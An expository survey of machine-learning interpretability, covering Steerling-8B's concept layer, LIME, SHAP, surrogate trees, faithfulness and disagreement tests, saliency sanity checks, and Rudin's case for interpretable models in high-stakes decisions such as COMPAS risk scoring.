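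For each position in a text, a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes a list of numbers h. A concept layer then splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each named concept has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h. The layer multiplies each direction by how active the concept is and adds up the results to get k. It obtains u in the same way from about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The score of a possible token y is

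score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that token and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.

This sum is exact by design, because ε is defined as the remainder. Anyone can read off how much a concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score of "olive", and can calculate how the score would change if the concept were more active in the sum. But the sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if ε made up most of the sum, the decomposition would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

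The guarantee also covers only the last step. The concept layer contains about 4% of the parameters, and the transformer that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. The developers do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but resemblance does not show that those passages caused the output.

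To check the labels, the developers showed people the words most typical of the passages for each of 100 concepts. In 55% of 303 responses, people thought the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. In blind ratings for 34 concepts, the machine-written labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, against 3.50 for labels that people had written and 2.72 or less for labels of similar concepts. These results are good evidence for the labels in the library, but they do not test what the trained model uses the concepts for. To test this, the developers had a language model judge whether the tokens that a concept promotes most strongly match its label. The average score was 3.81 out of 5 in the finished model. A concept could score 5 and still carry information beyond its label, as the one labelled "sports" does.

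How much the concepts contribute to the model's output also has to be measured. In the finished model, the concept layer, which includes both named and unnamed concepts, accounts for 89% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. If named concepts contributed 10%, unnamed concepts 80% and the remainder, ε, 10%, the layer's share would be 90%, even though only a tenth of the total came from concepts people could name. Removing ε would automatically raise the layer's share to 100%, but the developers kept it because the model performed considerably worse without it.

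The overlap between the named and unnamed parts (lower is better) fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during the middle stage of training, then rose to 2.86 when the model was trained to follow instructions. Some information that belongs to a named concept may therefore be reaching the output through unnamed ones.

Another test measured whether people could steer the text by adding a concept's direction to the transformer's internal layers. The exact sum does not predict the result, because the change passes through opaque layers first. After the first stage of training, steering expressed the chosen concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt, scoring 1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the quality of the text was much lower, at 0.97 against 1.59, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Further training that included steering raised its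 scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for text quality.

To see whether the concepts make a model less capable, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power. They found that the layer slightly shifted the relationship between computing power and performance, but the penalty did not grow with scale, and their four measures of interpretability improved. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8%. After instruction training, the gap was wider, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five such models averaging 45.4%. The other models also had different training data, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of the concepts.

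## Post-hoc explanation: attributions and surrogate models

Few developers build readable parts into a large model the way Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. People use post-hoc methods to explain other complex models. An attribution method explains a single prediction by assigning each feature a number for its contribution. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. Many of these methods work without access to the complex model's internals, as long as the user can run it on chosen inputs and see the outputs.

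Suppose the lender now considers only two warning signs, a missed payment (A) and high debts (B), and rejects anyone who has at least one of them. The output is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". The lender keeps the rule secret, so it is a black box to applicants. One applicant has high debts but no missed payment, and wants to know why the lender rejected them.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

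Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a simple formula may describe how a model behaves near one case, even if nothing simple describes the whole model. For a program that sorts documents by topic, the steps are:

1. Represent the document by the words it contains, even if the program itself uses something less readable.
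2. Make variants of the document by deleting random words.
3. Run the program on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is higher if the variant is closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using these weights and no more than a fixed number of words.

The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, the sum runs over the variants z, π(z) is the closeness weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For Ω, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, so LIME already relies on size as a proxy for interpretability. With images, the method greys out patches instead of deleting words.

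Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on new cases. The explanation for one message gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a coincidental pattern in the training data, which its accuracy did not reveal.

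The result depends on what counts as close. With two signs there are only four possible kinds of applicant, so a simplified version of LIME can use them all. Each sign on which a case differs from the rejected applicant multiplies that case's influence by a given factor. The table shows the fitted weights for the rejected applicant for each factor.

| Factor per differing sign | Missed payment | High debts |
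|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases count equally) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The first row describes the whole policy, in which both signs matter equally, while the last row comes close to describing this applicant's situation, in which only the debts matter. Neither row is wrong, but an applicant who sees only one cannot tell how much the other differs.

Most real uses involve too many variants to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample, and two runs can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear model if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case. The choice of readable parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a program labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro",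 no list of image patches can explain why.

### SHAP: dividing the gap from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. The share of feature i is

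φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The value v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The share is therefore the average change in the expected output from learning feature i, taken over all orders.

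Suppose half of all applicants have each sign, and the two signs are independent. Three of the four combinations lead to rejection, so the average output is 0.75. The applicant's output is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.25 to divide.

| Order | Learning there is no missed payment | Learning there are high debts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0.75 → 0.5, a change of −0.25 | 0.5 → 1, a change of +0.5 |
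| High debts first | 1 → 1, no change | 0.75 → 1, a change of +0.25 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.125 | +0.375 |

The two values add up to 0.25. The applicant learns from them that the high debts pushed the output above the average, and that the clean payment record pulled it down by a third as much.

The applicant can't tell from these attributions that paying off the debts would secure the loan. The attributions are also misleading about the payment record. With high debts, the lender rejects the applicant whether or not there is a missed payment, so the record made no difference to this decision. Its value of −0.125 comes entirely from the order in which one learns about the record before the debts.

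The same values can even come from a model that treats the applicant differently. Suppose the output is a score, and the lender rejects anyone who scores 0.5 or more:

| Model | Neither sign | High debts only | Missed payment only | Both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The alternative is a strange lending policy, but its average is also 0.75, and the applicant's SHAP values are again −0.125 and 0.375. Paying off the debts would lower the score to 0 in the original model, so the applicant would be accepted, but only to 0.5 in the alternative, so the applicant would be rejected again.

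Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the values plus the average output sum to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. This uniqueness holds only for a given way of calculating v(S).

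Suppose a different model uses only high debts, and in the lender's records the two signs always occur together. An applicant has both. One way to calculate v is to average over real applicants who match on the known features. Learning about the missed payment then reveals the debts, so each sign gets 0.25, although the model ignores missed payments. The alternative is to fill in the unknown features independently, which gives 0 to the missed payment and 0.5 to the debts. This is closer to how the model works, but it requires running the model on applicants with only one of the signs, and the records contain none. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first calculation, but list feature independence as an optional assumption that simplifies it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two calculations generally agree only if the features are independent.

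Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Seven features have 128 sets, and 30 have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP is faster because it evaluates only a sample of the sets. It then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

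### Global surrogate trees

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, while a global surrogate approximates the whole model. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) use a decision tree as the surrogate. Each split in a tree leaves fewer training cases on either side, so an ordinary tree learner soon runs out of data. When the tree is a surrogate, researchers can generate as many new cases as they need and label them with the black box.

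Their program first estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, then starts with a tree of one leaf. To split a leaf, it generates new cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that leaf, runs the black box on them and chooses the test that best separates the black box's answers. It keeps splitting the leaf that gives the largest improvement until the tree reaches a chosen size.

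Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity, or how well the tree's predictions match the black box's on new cases. For yes/no predictions they used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed positives and false positives. The tree scored 0.957 when it imitated a random forest for breast cancer, compared with 0.945 for a tree grown with CART. For a prostate cancer forest, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818.

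A surrogate tree with high fidelity makes predictions similar to the black box's, but it may reach them in a different way. If two features are correlated, the tree may test one while the black box uses the other. Trees extracted from the same model can also differ from each other. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one forest that predicted diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. On average, 67% of corresponding nodes were identical when the program generated 20,000 cases per split, and 52% when it generated 2,000. An older method reached 25% and 22%, respectively.

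### Testing faithfulness by removing features

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. In practice, the degree of faithfulness matters, but it is hard to measure because researchers rarely have a correct explanation for comparison.

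A common test of an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied this test to 100 cases from a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The words that LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked highest mattered more to the prediction than words ranked at random or by deleting one word at a time. In a medical triage task, the model was more confident when it was given only the top-ranked words than when it was given the whole description, presumably because the rest was distracting.

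These results favour LIME and SHAP, but the test suits both methods because they also compute their attributions by removing words. The scores also depend on how words are removed. On one task, Kernel SHAP's score fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when a placeholder replaced each removed word, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

Faithfulness also varies with the data. For each of two data sets, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined many models with nearly the same accuracy. It used a rank-based faithfulness score, on which random attributions get about 0 and perfect ones get 1. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models that predicted Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models that predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements. The attributions were informative in both cases, but a user who had seen only the housing results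 would trust the wine attributions too much.

### Disagreement between methods

If several methods explain the same prediction, their explanations can at least be compared. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared mainly about the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

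The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank in less than 10% of the top 11 places. On photographs divided into large segments, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two methods that scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

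Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods may disagree more as models become more complex. They found similar or stronger disagreement for a neural network compared with logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. But the methods also disagreed about the logistic regression, whose weights anyone can look up, so complexity cannot be the whole reason. At least some of the disagreement must come from differences in what the methods are designed to measure.

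In the lending example, the simplified LIME gives the missed payment a positive weight because having one tends to lead to rejection. SHAP gives it a negative value because this applicant does not have one. A measure that compares signs would count this as a disagreement, although both numbers are correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement more generally to how a method divides up the joint effect of several features and whether it accounts for the correlations between them.

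A user who doesn't know about these differences has little basis for choosing. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their work how they resolved them. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method; five had no clear way to resolve them; and two used a measure of fidelity. The paper's widely quoted finding that 86% had no principled approach refers to 12 of these 14 people, so it is a rough indication at best.

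Agreement between methods does not prove that their explanations are faithful either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods that agree can all be wrong. People can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

Explanations can also differ because the models they explain are of different types, even if each explanation is faithful to its own model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions for the same people across accurate models of different types. Attributions agreed more between two trees or two linear models than between a tree and a linear model. The disagreement was concentrated in cases near the boundary between two predictions, so a person there could get different reasons depending on which model the developer chose.

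### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A saliency map can look convincing because it highlights the object a person would look at, even if the map doesn't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the map after each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. A map that stays the same through these changes cannot explain what the network learned.

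Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. GradCAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network, also passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

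Randomising the network changed which pixels the Integrated Gradients map showed as counting for the prediction and which as counting against it, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a random network's map for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. If a photograph contains only one object, even a good method may highlight the same outline for a trained and an untrained network. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these images and passed. Its original failure is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first appeared, but judging maps by eye is still risky. Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, since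 a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

### Predicting what happens when a feature changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant may take a large positive attribution for debts to mean that lower debts would help. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

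Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

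When a model has only one feature, completeness allows only one attribution, the output minus the average output. If the predicted risk is 0.6 at the applicant's income and 0.4 on average, income's attribution is 0.2. It is 0.2 whether the risk rises or falls with income at that point, because predictions at incomes far from the applicant's can bring the average to 0.4 in either case.

The theorem extends this to many features. For any behaviour near a case and any attribution, there is a model with both. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of that behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". In the worst case,

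specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously, that the average includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include many piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal how they behave. The theorem does not cover the two lending models with equal SHAP values, because their features are binary, but SHAP fails on them in the same way.

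A worst case might never occur in practice, since training could favour well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images, and sampled 20 cases from each set. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

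These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to advise people on what to change, but they do not show that SHAP values divide the gap incorrectly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different theorem, that for very simple functions, attributions to single features fail even with one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed.

### Exact answers to narrow questions

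Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that much of this criticism comes from treating a correct answer to one question as the answer to another. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions and has meaning only relative to them. They propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should report, including the baseline and how the method treats absent features. The applicant's 0.375 is correct once its assumptions are stated, though few applicants would think to ask for that number. It is the average change in the expected output from learning about the debts, over both orders, in a population where the two signs are independent and equally common.

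A better approach is to start from the question. The applicant wants to know whether paying off the debts would change the decision if nothing else changed. Someone with access to the model can change that one feature, run the model again and get an exact answer. This is also a post-hoc explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove guarantees for it. In their example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the output cannot change faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. The person must also know what to ask, so a doctor who never thought of asthma would not have queried the pneumonia model about it.

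*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the more philosophical argument that a post-hoc explanation simplifies a black box much as a readable model simplifies the world, and scientists routinely learn from simplified models. On this view, an imperfect explanation can give real understanding if people know where it is wrong. The comparison works well for a scientist who wants to understand a phenomenon, but less well for the rejected applicant. A readable lending rule, however crude, is the rule that decided the applicant's case, while an unfaithful explanation describes a different one. Rudin argues that such explanations should therefore not be used for high-stakes decisions.

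### Between intrinsic and post-hoc

The lender's secret rule could be a decision tree with two splits, one for a missed payment and one for high debts. If the lender published the tree, the applicant could read it, but anyone could still compute SHAP values for it. The *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* notes that post-hoc methods also work on intrinsically interpretable models. The tree would remain just as readable, and the SHAP values would be separate from it. If only one applicant in ten had missed a payment, the applicant's values would change from −0.125 and 0.375 to −0.025 and 0.475, with the same tree and the same applicant. SHAP adds information about the population, which the tree does not contain, but leaves out the rule. A program that removes unnecessary conditions from a tree's path is closer to the line between intrinsic and post-hoc, because its result is a shorter version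 of the tree's rule.

For a linear model, intrinsic and post-hoc explanations are nearly the same. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so a reader who knows the weights and averages can calculate it without special software.

Whether a surrogate is a post-hoc explanation or an intrinsically interpretable model depends on its use as well as its readability. Suppose a bank uses a forest to make decisions and a small tree to explain them. The tree is a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness to the forest matters. If the bank retires the forest and lets the same tree decide, the tree becomes an intrinsically interpretable model. Its disagreements with the forest are no longer errors of explanation, but the bank now has to check the tree's accuracy. If the forest was right about 85%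 of applicants and the tree agreed with it on 95%, the tree's accuracy on these yes/no decisions could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

Methods that study a network's internal parts after training are harder to classify as intrinsic or post-hoc. Researchers may train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in the network's internal values. They may also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds those values from a few active features at a time, in the hope that people can name the features. Gao and colleagues class both as post-hoc because they are added to a finished model, and note that an autoencoder reproduces the internal values only approximately. Madsen and colleagues add that a successful probe shows that information about a concept is present, but not that the network uses it.

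Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal part by changing that part and observing the output. Gao and colleagues consider such interventions more faithful than other post-hoc methods, but say that the many small findings they produce are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Interventions can also expose weak explanations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The SHAP values modestly predicted the size of the effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test. They did not predict the direction, which the weights of a linear probe predicted with a correlation of 0.41.

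These methods examine the actual network instead of a stand-in, so they seem closer to reading the model than LIME does. They are still post-hoc, because a person cannot follow the network without them. A developer could insert the autoencoder into the network so that all later layers compute from its named features, as in a concept bottleneck. But the autoencoder is only approximate, so this would create a new model whose predictions might differ from the original's. The developer would have to test its accuracy again, as the bank would with its tree.

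## The argument for intrinsically interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, as they are in decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit, developers should use a readable model instead of explaining a black box. For the bank with a forest and a small tree that imitates it, this means letting the tree decide. The core of the argument fits into three premises and a conclusion:

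1. High-stakes decisions need explanations that are true of the model behind them.
2. A post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can find a readable model that is about as accurate as the best black box.
4. Developers should therefore use the readable model.

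Without premise 3, the argument would show only that black boxes have a drawback, and people might accept that drawback in return for fewer mistakes. If a readable model is just as accurate, the remaining objection is the work of building it. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computing time and more knowledge of the field, but thinks that avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra work when the stakes are high.

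Rudin also gives practical reasons for using interpretable models. Judges often know things that are not in the database. For example, the risk score COMPAS, which many American courts use, ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that separately. A judge who can't see what is in the score may assume that it already covers this. Explanations can also make faults harder to find, because both the original model and the one that explains it could be wrong.

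### A three-rule list against COMPAS

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example. Experts designed it from surveys, it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with the three-rule list CORELS learned from Florida data to predict arrests.

The accuracy figures come from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote. The researchers used records of 6,907 people from Broward County to predict whether each person would face a new criminal charge within two years. They had CORELS learn a list from nine tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth. The ten lists, all close variants of the three-rule list, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right 66.0%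 of the time when a score of 5 or more counted as predicting a new charge. Both figures varied by nearly two percentage points between tests, so the half-point difference is negligible.

Neither model predicts well. About 54% of these people faced no new charge, so predicting "no charge" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time. But eight other learning algorithms, including more complicated ones such as random forests, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from CORELS or from each other.

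COMPAS and the rule lists both wrongly predicted new charges for Black people more often than for white people, the pattern that led ProPublica journalists to call COMPAS racially biased in 2016. With the lists, a reader can see a possible reason. They use only age, sex and prior offences, and the Black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer criminal records, averaging 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white people. Knowing this does not make the lists fair, but it lets people debate whether those factors should be used.

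A short list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three entries has a 3% chance.

One weakness of the comparison is that the lists were trained on data from the same county as the people in the test, whereas courts in several states use COMPAS. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, found that models trained in Florida or Kentucky tended to predict worse in the other state, so part of the lists' success may come from local training. A court could take advantage of this by training its own list.

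The other weakness is that COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, the model would be interpretable if the company published it. The example therefore supports publishing the formula at least as much as it supports replacing complicated models. The comparison with random forests, which are too complex to read, is better evidence for Rudin's conclusion.

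Wang and colleagues, a group that also includes Rudin, tested this more widely. They predicted convictions for six categories of crime over six months and over two years, 12 problems in all. Black boxes were not significantly better than readable models on any of them. The readable models, including one that fits on a single page as a table of points, generally predicted better than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published score that several American states use. All of this concerns one kind of prediction, though, and a difficult one. When even the best model is wrong about a third of the time, there may be little more in the data for a complicated model to use.

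### Whether explanations of black boxes must be wrong

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, but her reason applies to explanations that are themselves models, such as surrogate trees, and not to every true statement about a black box. If a lender reruns its secret model without an applicant's debts and the model approves the loan, the statement "without the debts, you would have got the loan" can be completely true of the model, even though it could not replace the model.

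Rudin considers such statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would help depends on circumstances the database does not record. One applicant could easily pay off $1,000 of debt, while another would find it easier to wait until they had been in their job longer. The objection is that a statement may not be useful even when it is true.

The premise is more convincing for surrogates. Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and so people cannot trust it. The lender can partly address this by comparing the two predictions for each applicant and discarding the explanation when they differ, but even when they match, the surrogate may have arrived at its prediction in a different way from the black box.

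ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS may have gone wrong in this way. The journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still mattered after they accounted for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all. If risk falls steeply with age among young people and then levels off, a straight line for age fits badly, and a feature correlated with age, such as race, can partly make up for the error. The linear model could then predict the scores fairly well but misrepresent how COMPAS works.

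Faithful explanations can also be hard to compute. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* mentions proofs by two groups that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is NP-hard or worse for most non-trivial models, so no known method can find them quickly in every case. But these are worst-case results. Finding the best short rule list, a readable model, is also computationally hard in the worst case, yet CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

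The defence of post-hoc explanations as useful simplifications also applies to this premise. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them to idealizations, the deliberate simplifications that scientists make. A physicist who treats gas molecules as points that do not attract each other is wrong about the molecules, but can still explain why heating a sealed container of gas raises its pressure. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes this reply directly to Rudin's statement that explanations must be wrong, arguing that scientists have not traditionally demanded strict truth from their models. Sullivan also accepts that some explanations are deceptive, and looks for a way to distinguish them from legitimate idealizations.

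This defence works best for people who can find out where a simplification fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. The lender's data scientists can test an explanation by running the model as often as they like, but an applicant usually cannot run it.

According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), post-hoc explanations can give people a grasp of a model as a whole, in a weak sense, but do not let them understand why it produces its results. On a strict view, understanding why requires an account of how the model actually works, not only of how it might work. ProPublica's linear model was an account of how COMPAS might work. A researcher might find it useful as a hypothesis to test, but a defendant contesting a score needs to know how it was actually calculated.

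The claim that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong is therefore too strong. It is enough for Rudin's argument that people affected by a decision usually cannot tell where a general explanation of a black box is wrong. The experiments on faithfulness and disagreement between explanation methods support this weaker claim well.

### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin's third premise would be easier to believe if there were a general reason for simple, accurate models to exist. To argue for one, Rudin starts from limited data rather than relying on the world being simple. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people describe the same crimes in incompatible ways.

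Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into mathematics. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set is

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the extra loss that the developer will tolerate. If the best model misclassifies 15% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 16%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

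If the set is large, it probably contains something simple. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, 1% of them are accurate enough to be in the set, and 500 of the 100,000 are simple. If simplicity has nothing to do with accuracy, the chance that every simple model falls outside the set is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. At least one simple model is almost certain to be accurate. More generally, the chance of finding none is at most ε if

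Rashomon ratio ≥ 1 − ε^(1/m)

where m is the number of simple models. With 100,000 simple models in a larger class, and ε at 1%, it is enough for about 0.005% of the class to be accurate.

The weak point is the assumption that simple models are a random sample of the class, which Semenova and colleagues acknowledge is artificial. They also prove a more realistic version, which assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

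But this assumption can fail too. No short list of rules about individual pixels behaves much like a network that recognises birds, so even if there are a vast number of accurate networks, that gives no reason to expect an accurate list. The theorem's assumption is plausible when the simple models are flexible enough to approximate the complex ones, which is more likely with a few meaningful features than with thousands of pixels.

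Another theorem shows how much accuracy a developer could lose by searching only among simple models. If some simple model's true error is within γ of the best complex model's, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

True error means average loss over the whole population, b is the largest possible loss on one case, and n is the number of training cases. With b = 1, n = 6,907 (the Florida records), γ = 1 percentage point and ε = 1%, the square-root term is 1.8 points, so the total is at most 2.8 points. Since there are few simple models to choose from, the training error is also a fairly good guide to the error on new people. But nobody can check the condition in advance, because it depends on the whole population and the developer has only a sample.

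Developers therefore have to rely on indirect signs. Rudin and colleagues recommend a rule of thumb from the same research, which is to run several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, and see whether they perform similarly. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large, though this is only a correlation, and it may be worth searching for a simple model. Trying standard algorithms first saves effort because they are quick to run, while the search for an optimal sparse model can be slow. If logistic regression on a few features does well, the developer already has a readable model and does not need to infer that one exists.

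Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for regression (predicting a number). In all 52, allowing more complex models reduced the training error at first, but then the error stayed about the same while the Rashomon ratio fell, so most of the additional models were useless. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. This suggests that extra depth soon stops helping within a family of trees, but it doesn't show that a single tree can match a forest.

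A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for people who want reasons for a decision. Two equally accurate readable models may reject different applicants. Each model's explanation would accurately describe how that model works, but a rejected applicant could fairly ask why the lender chose that model over the other. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, though the applicant may not see it that way.

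### The accuracy cost on tables of data

Whether readable models are accurate enough is an empirical question. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, in practice tables whose columns have names such as "age" and "income". In one of Rudin's projects, on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Benchmarks on fixed data sets do not capture this benefit. Rudin also cites a credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked for a black box with explanations. An additive model won one of the prizes, and the readable and unreadable entries performed equally well.

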